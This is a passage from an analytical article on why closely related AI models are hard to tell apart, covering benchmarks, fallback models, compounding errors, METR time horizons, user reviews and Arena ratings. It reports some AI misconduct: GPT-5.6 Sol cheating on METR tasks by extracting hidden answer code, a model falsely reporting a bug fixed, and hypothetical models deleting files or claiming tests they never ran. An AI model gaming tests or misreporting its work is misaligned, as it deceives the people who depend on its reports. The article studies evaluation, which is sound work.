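The guide also warns that when Opus 5 reviews code, it may take an instruction such as "be conservative" literally and report fewer bugs. A benchmark with that phrase in its prompt could make Opus 5 look worse at finding bugs than it is.

A developer who writes for the Insight Tech APAC Blog (2026) tested the advice on double-checking and found that an extra self-review step added up to $25 to the cost without meaningfully improving the outcome. The project accepted the code on the first attempt in all five runs of Opus 5, including three without the extra step. Those three successes are weak evidence that the step is useless, because a model with a 37% success rate would still succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time.

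Fable may benefit from simpler prompts too. In advice quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic says that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. None of this shows which model old prompts hurt more. A fair test would run both models with the old prompt and again with a prompt tuned for each.

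The harness can also matter about as much as the choice between closely related models. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Opus 5 scored 90.8%, 3.4 points higher than Fable 5's 87.4%. When Anthropic had ten copies of a pre-release configuration of Opus 5 work as a team, they scored 3.1 points higher than the best result for a single copy.

A model sometimes loses points because of a formatting rule in the harness. In Anthropic's earlier runs of DRACO, a test of research reports, models had to put their reports between two tags. Models running at high effort occasionally left the tags out, so the grader treated complete reports as empty, and the high-effort scores partly measured whether models remembered the tags. Anthropic fixed this by having the model save its report to a file.

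### Which score answers which question

Vals AI's results for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench show how far apart the answers to different questions can be. Of 262 tasks, 195 involved a fallback model. Vals AI gives the first two scores below, and the third follows from them:

| Question | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What does a customer get with fallback on? | 60 of 262 | 22.90% |
| What does a customer get if refusals count as failures? | 28 of 262 | 10.69% |
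| How well does Fable 5.1 do when it works alone? | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The third score comes closest to measuring the model's own ability, but the 67 tasks that passed the classifiers may have been easier than the others. It would be more accurate to run every task without safeguards, at the best effort setting and with a prompt tuned for the model. For the Fable line, only Anthropic and approved users of Mythos can come close to testing it this way.

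To know what they will get, customers need scores measured with the safeguards on and the settings they would use. The timing of refusals also matters. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on most of its biology benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started its analysis. Without a fallback, the customer may lose that work. When Fable 5.1 did answer, it avoided many of Opus 5's reasoning errors.

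Comparing related models at the same cost per task shows what a given budget buys. At $2.20 per task on the Intelligence Index, Opus 5 scores 45, and Fable 5.1 isn't available at that price. At $6 per task, Fable 5.1 scores 53 and Opus 5 scores 51.

Some published comparisons run the models under different conditions. Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by 0.9 points on the OfficeQA test, but Anthropic ran Opus 5 with its safeguards and fallback on and Mythos 5 without them. The scores therefore compare Opus 5 as customers receive it with a less restricted form of Mythos 5.

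Fallback rates in a benchmark may also differ greatly from a customer's. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on 2% of GDPval-AA tasks and 74% of SRE Bench tasks. If the main model passes 80% of tasks and the fallback passes 60%, the pass rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points in an office where 1% of requests trigger a fallback, and by 10 points in a biology laboratory where half do.

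## Why would a difference show only in long use?

"Long use" can mean one job that takes hours or hundreds of short jobs over several weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same distinction when it defines task length. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Debugging a complex system can be one long task, because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Small errors have time to build up in a single long job, while rare faults have more chances to appear over many short ones.

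### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and one wrong step ruins the job:

chance of finishing = *q*<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and a closely related one gets 99.5%. By Miller's formula, a test of single steps would need about 4,700 items to detect that half-point gap reliably. But on a job of 100 steps, the first model would finish 37% of the time and the second 61%.

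| Steps in the job | 99% per step | 99.5% per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 17.3 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 24.0 |
| 138 | 25.0% | 50.1% | 25.1 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 |

The gap is widest at about 138 steps. After that it shrinks as both models get closer to always failing. A job can therefore be too long, as well as too short, to show a difference between two closely related models. Halving the error rate also doubles the length of job a model can finish with the same chance of success. The weaker model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and the stronger one has an even chance of finishing 138.

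The calculation assumes that errors strike each step independently and that the model never recovers from one. Real agents often do recover. They run the code, read the error message and try again. If a model repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm, the formula becomes:

chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*))<sup>*n*</sup>

If both models repair 90% of their errors, they finish the 100-step job about 90% and 95% of the time, and the gap falls from 24 points to about 5. Different repair rates can reverse the order. If the less accurate model repairs 90% of its errors and the more accurate one only 50%, the less accurate model finishes 90% of the time and the other 78%. Two models that are equally accurate on every step can also have very different completion rates on a long job because one is better at noticing its mistakes, a difference that a test made of single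 steps would miss.

Recovering from errors matters especially for Opus 5, because Anthropic describes it as much stronger at verifying its work and trying again until it succeeds. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer at a trading firm asked for a program to read market data from a new exchange. Opus 5 had no live data to test against, so it built its own system to check that the program read the data correctly. Earlier models had failed at the job even with extensive plans from the engineer. The example doesn't include Fable 5, so it doesn't show which of the two models corrects more of its errors.

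The assumption of independence is doubtful too. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, about the length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks.

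Failures on long tasks therefore depend heavily on the task. Many tasks probably contain an obstacle that the model can't get past, however often it tries. This can weaken compounding but doesn't rule it out, since a longer job has more places for such an obstacle. Suppose the siblings make all their errors in half of the jobs, at rates of 2% and 1% per step. Their average accuracy per step is the same as before, but they now finish 57% and 68% of 100-step jobs. The gap is 12 points instead of 24.

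### Faults too rare to show up in a trial

A model can do nearly everything well but occasionally do something bad, such as deleting a file or reporting a test it never ran. If one model does this in 1% of tasks and a closely related one does it in 3%, someone who tries each on 50 tasks has a 61% chance of seeing no faults from the first and a 22% chance of seeing none from the second.

Even when faults appear, such a trial often gives the wrong impression. The worse model shows more faults than the better one in about 62% of trials. They tie in 26%, and the better model looks worse in the remaining 12%. The user needs about 100 tasks with the worse model and 300 with the better one to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. At ten tasks a day, five days a week, that would take two weeks for the worse model and six for the better one.

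On a 500-item benchmark, one model would make about 5 faults and the other about 15, a difference of two percentage points. But a fault lowers the score only if the grader checks for it, and an automated test of the finished program may not detect a deleted file or a false report.

Rare faults would explain why some people sour on a model after a good first impression, as Max Leander did with Opus 5, but they can't explain every such reversal. People also try harder tasks as they grow more confident, and the novelty of a new model wears off. Many of the faults users described weren't rare. Mowshowitz quotes a user who said that Opus 5 consistently "forgets" to read a project's documentation and improvises unless reminded. A fault that frequent should appear on the first day if the trial project has documentation.

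### What a short item leaves out

Many benchmark items state the task precisely and end when the model answers. Longer work usually requires deciding what the task is, keeping to a plan as circumstances change, and sometimes dividing the work among several agents. A model could be worse at any of these and still do well on short items.

#### Unclear instructions

In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at the coding company Cursor, says his team built CursorBench because public scores had stopped matching developers' reactions. One task gives the model only an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model challenges them. Schmidt says that with Fable 5 he no longer had to repeat his goals, spell out solutions or audit the results.

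CursorBench ought to show a difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 if they differ in how well they handle vague requests. On version 3.2, Opus 5 came within half a point of Fable. Either the two models are about equally good at guessing what a user means, or the difference appears only over a longer exchange. The Fable line also misunderstands instructions at times. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before release on some of METR's hardest software tasks, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on.

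#### Keeping to a plan

For his favourite test of planning, Schmidt connected a Claude Opus model to a space-flight simulator, asked it to build a rocket and land it on the moon, and let it run for 12 to 16 hours. The rocket kept running out of fuel in orbit, and the model would then add so much that the rocket was too heavy to leave the atmosphere. Fable 5, given the same one-line prompt, first flew a mission to orbit to collect data. It landed on the moon a few attempts later, and the whole run took a couple of hours.

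Schmidt says Opus did "local reasoning" and Fable "global reasoning". Mowshowitz describes Opus 5 and Fable 5 in almost the same way, and one of the users he quotes compares Fable to a grandmaster playing classical chess and Opus 5 to one playing blitz. But Schmidt describes only one long run of each model, in a story Anthropic published to promote Fable, and the story doesn't specify the version of Opus. If that version was older than Opus 5, the result reflects general progress as well as the difference between the two model lines.

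Ethan Mollick compared the relevant pair, Opus 5 and Fable, and found Opus 5 as good on shorter tasks. On longer tasks, he wrote, Opus 5 "would not deliver as complete a set of work". He describes Opus 5 doing less of the job than Fable would have done, whereas compounding errors would leave the job broken. A short task usually fixes how much work there is, so a model has little chance to do less. In an open-ended job, the stopping point depends partly on the model. Another user complained that Opus 5 handed every task to other agents and then stopped until he pressed it to continue.

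Mollick doesn't say how many long tasks he tried, and he knew which model he was using. Still, his account fits what Anthropic told customers, as quoted in besthub.dev's *Claude Fable 5 Real-World Test Shows Bigger Lead on Complex Tasks*: Fable 5's lead over other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. Anthropic made that claim before Opus 5 existed. In the scores quoted beside it, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 11 points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 16 on the hardest part of FrontierCode. Those tests differ in strictness and difficulty as well as length, so we can't attribute the wider gap to length alone.

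Later evidence also doesn't separate length from difficulty, because long jobs tend to be hard. In November, Mowshowitz recommended Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5 for work that was difficult, very complex or long, and Fable 5.2 made its largest gain on the lengthy freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. On APEX-Agents, where tasks take several hours, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the more expensive Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 was also newer, but the result shows that length doesn't automatically favour the higher tier.

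#### Directing other agents

When one model directs others, a mistake in its plan can waste the work of all of them. Several users Mowshowitz quotes settled on Fable 5 as the director and Opus 5 as the worker. One switched to this arrangement after Fable fixed a problem that Opus could not. Evan Daniel told Fable to delegate as much as reasonable to Opus agents and report back on how they did. Fable consistently reported that they wrote good code, noticed errors in the specification and handled badly written requests well.

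The user who complained that Opus 5 kept busy without making progress had first used Fable as the director, so his experience gives a rough before-and-after comparison. Fable used up his subscription's allowance too quickly, and he gave the role to Opus. The work became disjointed, though he still thought Opus was great at long coding runs. If he is right, the problem was more with coordinating the work than with its length. Another user found Opus 5 weaker as a project manager but good enough at the tasks themselves. But Alex Guichet's preferred mix of price and performance had Opus 5 in charge of agents running Grok 4.5, a cheaper model from xAI.

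These reports describe models directing projects, a role that most benchmark items don't include. However, the reports come from a handful of people, and the two models didn't direct the same project from the same starting point.

#### Later stages of a task

Closely related models sometimes differ only at a later stage of a job. The clearest measured example is Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz evaluation, where Opus 5 kept up with Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but fell far behind at the next stage. Suppose two models each pass the first stage 80% of the time, but one then passes the second stage 25% of the time and the other 75%. They would finish the whole job 20% and 60% of the time, respectively.

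Length may have little to do with the OSS-Fuzz result, though. Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so the model may lack a specialised skill that the second stage needs. A short test of that skill alone might have shown the same gap. The result is a reason to test every stage of a job, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 gets worse as work goes on.

### The cost of supervision

People who use agents for long jobs usually check and correct the work along the way, which can turn a large difference in the models' success into a smaller difference in the users' effort.

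If a user checks the work after every ten steps and catches and repairs every error, the earlier sibling models, with 99% and 99.5% accuracy per step, would both finish every 100-step job, so a record of finished jobs would not distinguish them. But the user would have to make about one repair per job with the weaker model and one every two jobs with the stronger. With the stronger model, the user could also check only every 20 steps, halving the number of checks, and still find errors in about the same share of stretches, roughly one in ten.

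Benchmarks usually report what the model costs but not how much time a person spends watching it. That time can be worth more than the difference in price. On CursorBench, Fable 5 cost $9.09 more per task than Opus 5. For a company whose engineers cost $90 an hour, Fable would be the better buy only if it saved more than about six minutes of an engineer's attention on each task.

Users disagree about whether Fable saves that time. Among those Mowshowitz quotes, Dan Raviv said that Opus 5 needed much more hand-holding than Fable for general programming. A reader who used Opus 5 for office work thought it needed more than even Opus 4.8, because it jumped to wrong conclusions. But Max Marty trusted Opus 5 to weigh up large changes to a program with less hand-holding. In a testimonial Anthropic chose for its announcement, a customer said he let Opus 5 run his development systems for a weekend,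 and it consulted him only when a decision needed his judgement.

A controlled experiment would give stronger evidence than such reports, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one. METR randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active human time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, or about 1.8 times as fast.

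The experiment measures how far the work gets for each hour of a person's attention, which is what a supervisor cares about. Random assignment also prevents the better programmers from all choosing the better model. But Opus 4.6 was about four months older than Fable 5, so some of the speed-up may come from general progress in AI, and the pilot covers only one task. Repeating it with Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.6 would compare the sibling models directly.

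### What time horizons show about siblings

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, then runs the model on them and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, not how long the model runs.

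Estimates exist for three older pairs of sibling models. tdko, a LessWrong user, compiled most of METR's figures, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the one for Opus 4.5.

| Cheaper sibling | 50% horizon | More expensive sibling | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 minutes | Claude Opus 4 | 80 minutes | 1.2 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 78 minutes | OpenAI o3 | 92 minutes | 1.2 |
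| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 113 minutes | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | about 2.6 |

The more expensive model has the longer horizon in every pair, which fits the compounding argument. But the estimates are very uncertain. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so an estimate of 80 minutes could mean a true horizon anywhere from 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range that includes the estimate for Sonnet 4.5.

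Overlapping intervals don't prove that two siblings are equal. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set, and some of that error cancels in a comparison because both models attempt largely the same tasks. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%, although such a change would probably move both siblings' horizons in the same direction. A ratio of 1.2 is weak evidence of a difference in either pair alone. The ratio of 2.6 is stronger evidence, but Opus 4.5 was also two months newer than Sonnet 4.5.

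The models of 2026 are even harder to measure because they succeed on most of the tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and says that the tests can hardly distinguish levels of ability in this range. METR regarded any measurement above 16 hours on its earlier set of tasks as unreliable. It tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

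METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. When METR discarded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considered none of these figures robust. The choice of scoring rule can change the result 24-fold, which would hide any plausible difference between closely related models.

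METR has since added longer tasks and more tasks that depend on judgement, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had to estimate most of the human completion times in the new set.

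Even a model with a long measured horizon can run into trouble early in real work. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. Faisal cites calculations by the investor Ramez Naam from companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, whereas extrapolating from METR's chart would give roughly 5 and 11 hours. If Naam is right, a difference between sibling models could show up in a real job of half an hour.

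### When long use hides the difference

Working with a model for a long time doesn't always reveal how good it is. The programmer Simon Willison had a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 for a weekend in November 2025 and used it to work on a new version of sqlite-utils, his database tool (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). The work came to 20 sets of changes across 39 files over two days, and Opus did most of it. When the preview expired on Sunday evening, some problems were still unsolved. Willison went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

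He wrote that real programming was a less effective test than he had expected. He wasn't confident that his tasks could have revealed a meaningful difference, and he didn't conclude that the two models were equal. Opus had already done several large reorganisations of the code, so Sonnet may have had easier work. Still, an experienced programmer had used the models seriously for two days, and METR's estimates for the same pair differed by a factor of about 2.6. If extended use reliably exposed differences between closely related models, he should have had a good chance of noticing one.

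A programmer's own speed may limit how much time a faster model saves. If the programmer spends 70% of the time deciding what to do and reviewing the results, and 30% waiting for the model, a model that works twice as fast cuts the total time by only 15%. That is easy to miss when tasks vary in size. A difference in quality is also easy to miss if the programmer catches most errors from either model in a routine review.

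People also learn what a model can do and stop asking it to do things it can't. They divide large jobs into smaller ones, add reminders and send the hardest problems elsewhere. Matt Wigdahl told Mowshowitz that he had switched to Opus 5 for everything and planned to use Fable only where he needed a bigger model. Schmidt's team at Cursor gives routine work to lighter models and saves Fable for problems that need a more capable one.

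This sorting can make the stronger model look worse. Suppose both models succeed on 95% of easy tasks, but on hard ones the cheaper model succeeds 40% of the time and the more expensive one 70%. If a user gives the cheaper model only easy tasks and the more expensive one an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, the cheaper model will succeed 95% of the time and the more expensive one 82.5%. After months of use, this person could honestly report that the cheaper model is more reliable.

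## How do users judge closely related models in practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic released new coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same day in February 2026. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, barely looked at the benchmark scores. He noticed that Opus did a bit better on search and that Codex used far fewer tokens per answer, but neither fact convinced him that one model was much better. In *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), he argues that users can no longer learn much from the scores companies publish with a release. From about 2023 to 2025, companies were still adding basic abilities such as tool use and extended reasoning, and users could notice the improvement behind a higher score in an ordinary chat. He thinks the differences between the best agents are now too small to notice that way.

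Lambert used both models about equally for several days of his normal work. Codex needed more detailed instructions for chores such as tidying up a set of code changes, and it sometimes skipped files. It also seemed slightly better at finding bugs, though he based that opinion partly on other people's reports. He concluded that there was no simple rule for choosing an agent, and that people would have to keep using several.

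Splitting work evenly between two models shows how much supervision each one needs, which a single prompt rarely does. It takes days of attention and often a second subscription. Lambert compared rival models in different harnesses, which may explain some of what he noticed. Closely related models usually run in the same harness, so differences between them are easier to attribute to the models themselves.

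### Private test prompts

Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The model has to write the picture as SVG, a format that describes shapes in text. The test takes minutes and costs little. In November 2026, Willison ran it on two OpenAI siblings and published the cost of each drawing:

| Effort | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.41¢ | 11.55¢ |
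| Xhigh | 6.74¢ | 17.70¢ |
| Max | 13.69¢ | 88.71¢ |

Every drawing had a recognisable pelican and bicycle. Astra's drawing at max effort had the most detail, including layered feathers and a red scarf, but Sol's bird also pedalled convincingly. Astra's drawing cost 6.5 times as much as Sol's. Astra's price per token is four times Sol's, so it must have used about 60% more tokens.

Such pictures are hard to judge as evidence of ability. Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, asks which model is better if one puts the pelican's feet correctly on the pedals and the other adds spokes to the wheels. He sees a similar problem with word puzzles. Some strong models fail particular trick questions for no obvious reason, and a puzzle tricky enough that current models fail it is a weaker guide to their general ability.

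Willison also uses a harder prompt, which asks for an animation in which Yonkers, a city just north of New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. He thought neither of OpenAI's models, Sol and Astra, turned the city into a robot as well as Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did. On that point, the prompt didn't distinguish Sol from Astra.

A company is unlikely to have trained its model on a prompt that only one person knows. The pelican prompt may have lost this advantage now that it is famous. Even a good private test covers only what its owner cares about. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026), a developer's own test of Opus 5, warns readers that the result doesn't prove Opus 5 is better than Fable 5 at their work.

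### Saving the tasks a model fails

Willison treats the pelican test as a stopgap. He would rather have a collection of tasks that are slightly too hard for the best models. He advises people to save any task that a model fails and try it on later models, a tip he got from Ethan Mollick. By November 2025, models had solved nearly all of the tasks in his own collection. He would also like companies to publish prompts that failed on the previous model and work on the new one.

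Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 included examples of this kind. In one, Anthropic gave the model a real bug in a popular program for installing software. Opus 5 found the root cause and handled a case that the community's fix had missed. An unnamed competing model fixed only the symptom and reported that the bug was gone.

Saving the tasks a model fails takes almost no effort and avoids spending time on tasks every model can do. But a fair comparison of two closely related models has to include failures by both. In the earlier example of a 500-item test, the second model solved 22 of the 100 items the first model failed. Someone who saved only the first model's failures would see those 22 wins but miss the 17 items on which the first model did better. The model that failed a task should also try it again, because it may have failed by chance.

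### Running two models on the same job

In July 2026, Mowshowitz recommended using more than one model for most tasks when the user had the time and tokens and wasn't confident that one model would get the answer right. He ran Fable or Opus alongside Sol, and sometimes all three, then chose the best answer or combined parts of several. When he used Sol as an editor, its false alarms annoyed him, but it also made useful comments that no other model had made.

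Both of his pairs combine a Claude model with an OpenAI model. Two models from the same family might add less to each other's answers, since they share slightly more errors. But for someone choosing between them, giving both the same job is the most direct test.

A user who compares two models on the same task pays for two answers and has to read both, and judging them can take even longer than reading them. Goedecke often gives an agent the same problem he is working on himself. He loses little time if it fails and gets a second opinion if it succeeds, but he can judge the solution only because he has done the work too. When GPT-5 came out, the general view was that it was weak. Three months later, its coding version had become Goedecke's favourite model for agent work.

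The podcast host Claire Vo made the comparison blind, meaning that she didn't know which model had produced which output. Vo (2026), in *My Surprising Verdict on Claude Opus 5*, describes how she gave seven models six jobs, including writing product requirements, building prototypes and sorting bug reports. She scored the outputs herself, and GPT-5.5 scored them as well. Her index was supposed to give 70% of the weight to her scores and 30% to GPT-5.5's. These are the top five models, with that weighted average recalculated in the last column:

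| Model | Vo's score | GPT-5.5's score | Published index | Recalculated index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77 | 88 | 78 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 89 | 77 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 90 | 76 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 85 | 69 | 64.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55 | 81 | 66 | 62.8 |

Several published figures don't match the stated weights. In the recalculated index, Opus 5 still ranks first, but Sonnet 5 falls from second place to fourth.

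Vo's own scores put Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5, a related but more expensive model, by 22 points. Yet she hated working with Opus 5, which she found timid, wordy and too dependent on her approval. She scored the finished work with the model names hidden, which let her judge its quality separately from the experience of working with each model. This took a lot of effort, because the prototypes alone gave her dozens of outputs to score.

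### Asking one model to review another

A second model can check the first one's finished work. In *Opus 5 Won the Bake-Off*, Scott advises teams to do this instead of trusting a model's own report that its code passes every test. *Weather Report* (2026), the software company StrongDM's public list of the models it uses, lists GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's preferred model for writing code in February, with critiques and suggestions from Opus.

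Anthropic recommends pairing closely related models, so that a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one when needed. Anthropic reports that on SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price. These figures don't show how much the advice helped, because Anthropic doesn't give Sonnet 5's score without the adviser alongside them.

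When one model reviews another's work, it can find faults that a user would miss, but someone still has to check that the faults are real. The review also covers only one model's mistakes, so a user comparing two closely related models would need each to review the other's work.

Scores from a model judge can differ greatly from a person's. In Vo's test, GPT-5.5 scored the top five models within 9 points of each other, while Vo's own scores for them spanned 25 points. GPT-5.5 rated Sonnet 5 one point above Opus 5, although Vo had put Opus 25 points ahead. It scored Sol, another OpenAI model, highest, but by only one point.

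### Reaction threads and vibe checks

Few people have time to test every release, so many rely on what others say. Mowshowitz groups the posts he collects by theme, such as coding or complaints about style. Within days of a release, a reader can see what biologists, forecasters and game developers thought of the model.

These collections can contain faults that nobody had thought to test for. The developer Theo Browne tried GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and asked it to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. In feedback that Willison quotes, Browne says the model stopped after two hours with a question about which of two obscure file names one of its reviewer agents was using, long after a short test would have ended.

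Users' experiences of the same model can differ widely. One commenter on Mowshowitz's July article found Opus 5 worse than the much older Opus 4.5 for their own programming. After reading many reactions and discussions at work, the commenter concluded that both the good and the bad experiences were real.

A review is more useful when the reader knows which models the reviewer tends to like. Mowshowitz divides Claude users into four groups: people who like each new model more, people who think Opus 4.6 was the last good one, people who prefer something older, and people who use them all. A complaint about Opus 5's manner from someone who prefers Opus 4.6 may mean little to a reader who enjoys the newer models.

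Some publications review models more thoroughly. The media company Every publishes vibe checks (informal judgements from using a model, without a fixed score) based on its staff's work. For Every's *Vibe Check* (2025) of Opus 4.5, the team spent several days using the model on projects ranging from quickly made phone apps to working commercial code. The model also failed an editing test.

The company reviewed Opus 5 after a week of use. *Vibe Check* (Shipper and Parrott, 2026) reports that the model argued with instructions and had trouble with the team's existing workflows. A week of ordinary work can uncover such problems, but it takes far more staff time than running a few prompts.

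Mowshowitz writes that Shipper also couldn't find a place for Opus 5 in his routine. Shipper thought there was usually room for only two models, and he already used Sol for everyday work and Fable for the hardest tasks. A reviewer can therefore reject a capable related model because the ones he already uses cover his needs.

### Company tests and published defaults

A business that handles many similar tasks can build its own benchmark, as Cursor did with CursorBench. Anthropic suggests choosing problems from real work, including some that current tools handle badly, and letting the team define success. Building the test takes time, but the business can rerun it for each release.

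StrongDM publishes a list of the models it uses for different tasks, without scores. In the list of 28 September 2026, it uses GPT-6 Astra for hard problems in computer science and mathematics, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to coordinate quality checks. It uses Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, to manage its servers and software releases because Luna is "good enough" and switching would bring only marginal improvements. Opus 5.5 does most of the design, security review and writing. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also each write a plan, and a model merges the two. The list includes no Fable model.

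According to its change log, StrongDM tried alternatives to GPT-5.3-Codex for writing code in April and found no reason to switch. In June, it considered Opus 4.8 useful for a second opinion but thought it used too many tokens for everyday work. Because StrongDM depends on these models, its list is better evidence of lasting preferences than a first-day reaction. But without the test results, outsiders can't tell how close each decision was.

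### How blind votes become ratings

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects blind votes from the public. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer or declares a tie.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, *s*:

chance that A beats B = *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>)

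Leaderboards usually convert each model's strength *s* to a rating *R* on a scale like the one used in chess, where *R* is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*s*) plus a constant. The chance of winning then follows the Elo formula used earlier for AA-Briefcase. But Elo and Bradley–Terry calculate the ratings differently. Elo adjusts them after every contest, by an amount that depends on a setting the operator chooses. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers found Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on such settings. Bradley–Terry takes all the votes together and finds the ratings that make them most probable.

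*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model. The votes must be an unbiased sample, every model must be linked to every other through a chain of comparisons, and preferences must be consistent from one pair to the next. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, the formula predicts that A will beat C four times as often as it loses. Real votes might not follow this pattern if A and C are good at different things.

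The AA-3D leaderboard rates sibling models from blind votes on 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes. In November, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reported ratings of 1,271 for Fable 5.2, 1,204 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1,202 for Opus 5.5. Fable's 67-point lead over Sonnet converts to a win rate like this:

1 / (1 + 10^(−67/400)) ≈ 0.595

Voters would therefore prefer Fable's scene to Sonnet's about 59.5% of the time. Based on the published 95% intervals, and assuming independent errors, Fable's true win rate is probably between 54% and 65%. Sonnet would beat Opus 50.3% of the time, so those two are practically level.

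Small rating gaps need a great many votes to confirm. The next table applies Miller's sample-size formula to direct contests between two models, ignoring ties:

| Rating gap | Stronger model's win rate | Votes needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | about 240,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 67 | 59.5% | 210 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 90 |

No single user could cast enough votes to confirm the smallest differences between models. A public site can collect far more votes, but its voters' prompts and tastes may not match a particular user's. *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard that compares preferences across demographic groups, found that preferences differed more by age than by any other factor it studied. Participants readily chose an overall winner but often declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety.

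### What can distort the votes

Voters may reward length or attractive formatting as well as better content. If they chose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a model that always wrote more would gain about 35 rating points over its sibling. Operators can correct for this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = difference in strength + *b* × difference in length

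Here *b* is the effect of length, which the calculation estimates from the votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source rating code, mentions a style-controlled leaderboard. Correcting for length involves a judgement, though, since an answer may be longer because it is more complete.

Other biases come from how the site presents the answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters favoured the answer on the left when Arena turned some ordinary chats into contests. Models also did better if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

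A company can also enter a model it has adapted to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. Arena then added the version Meta had released for download.

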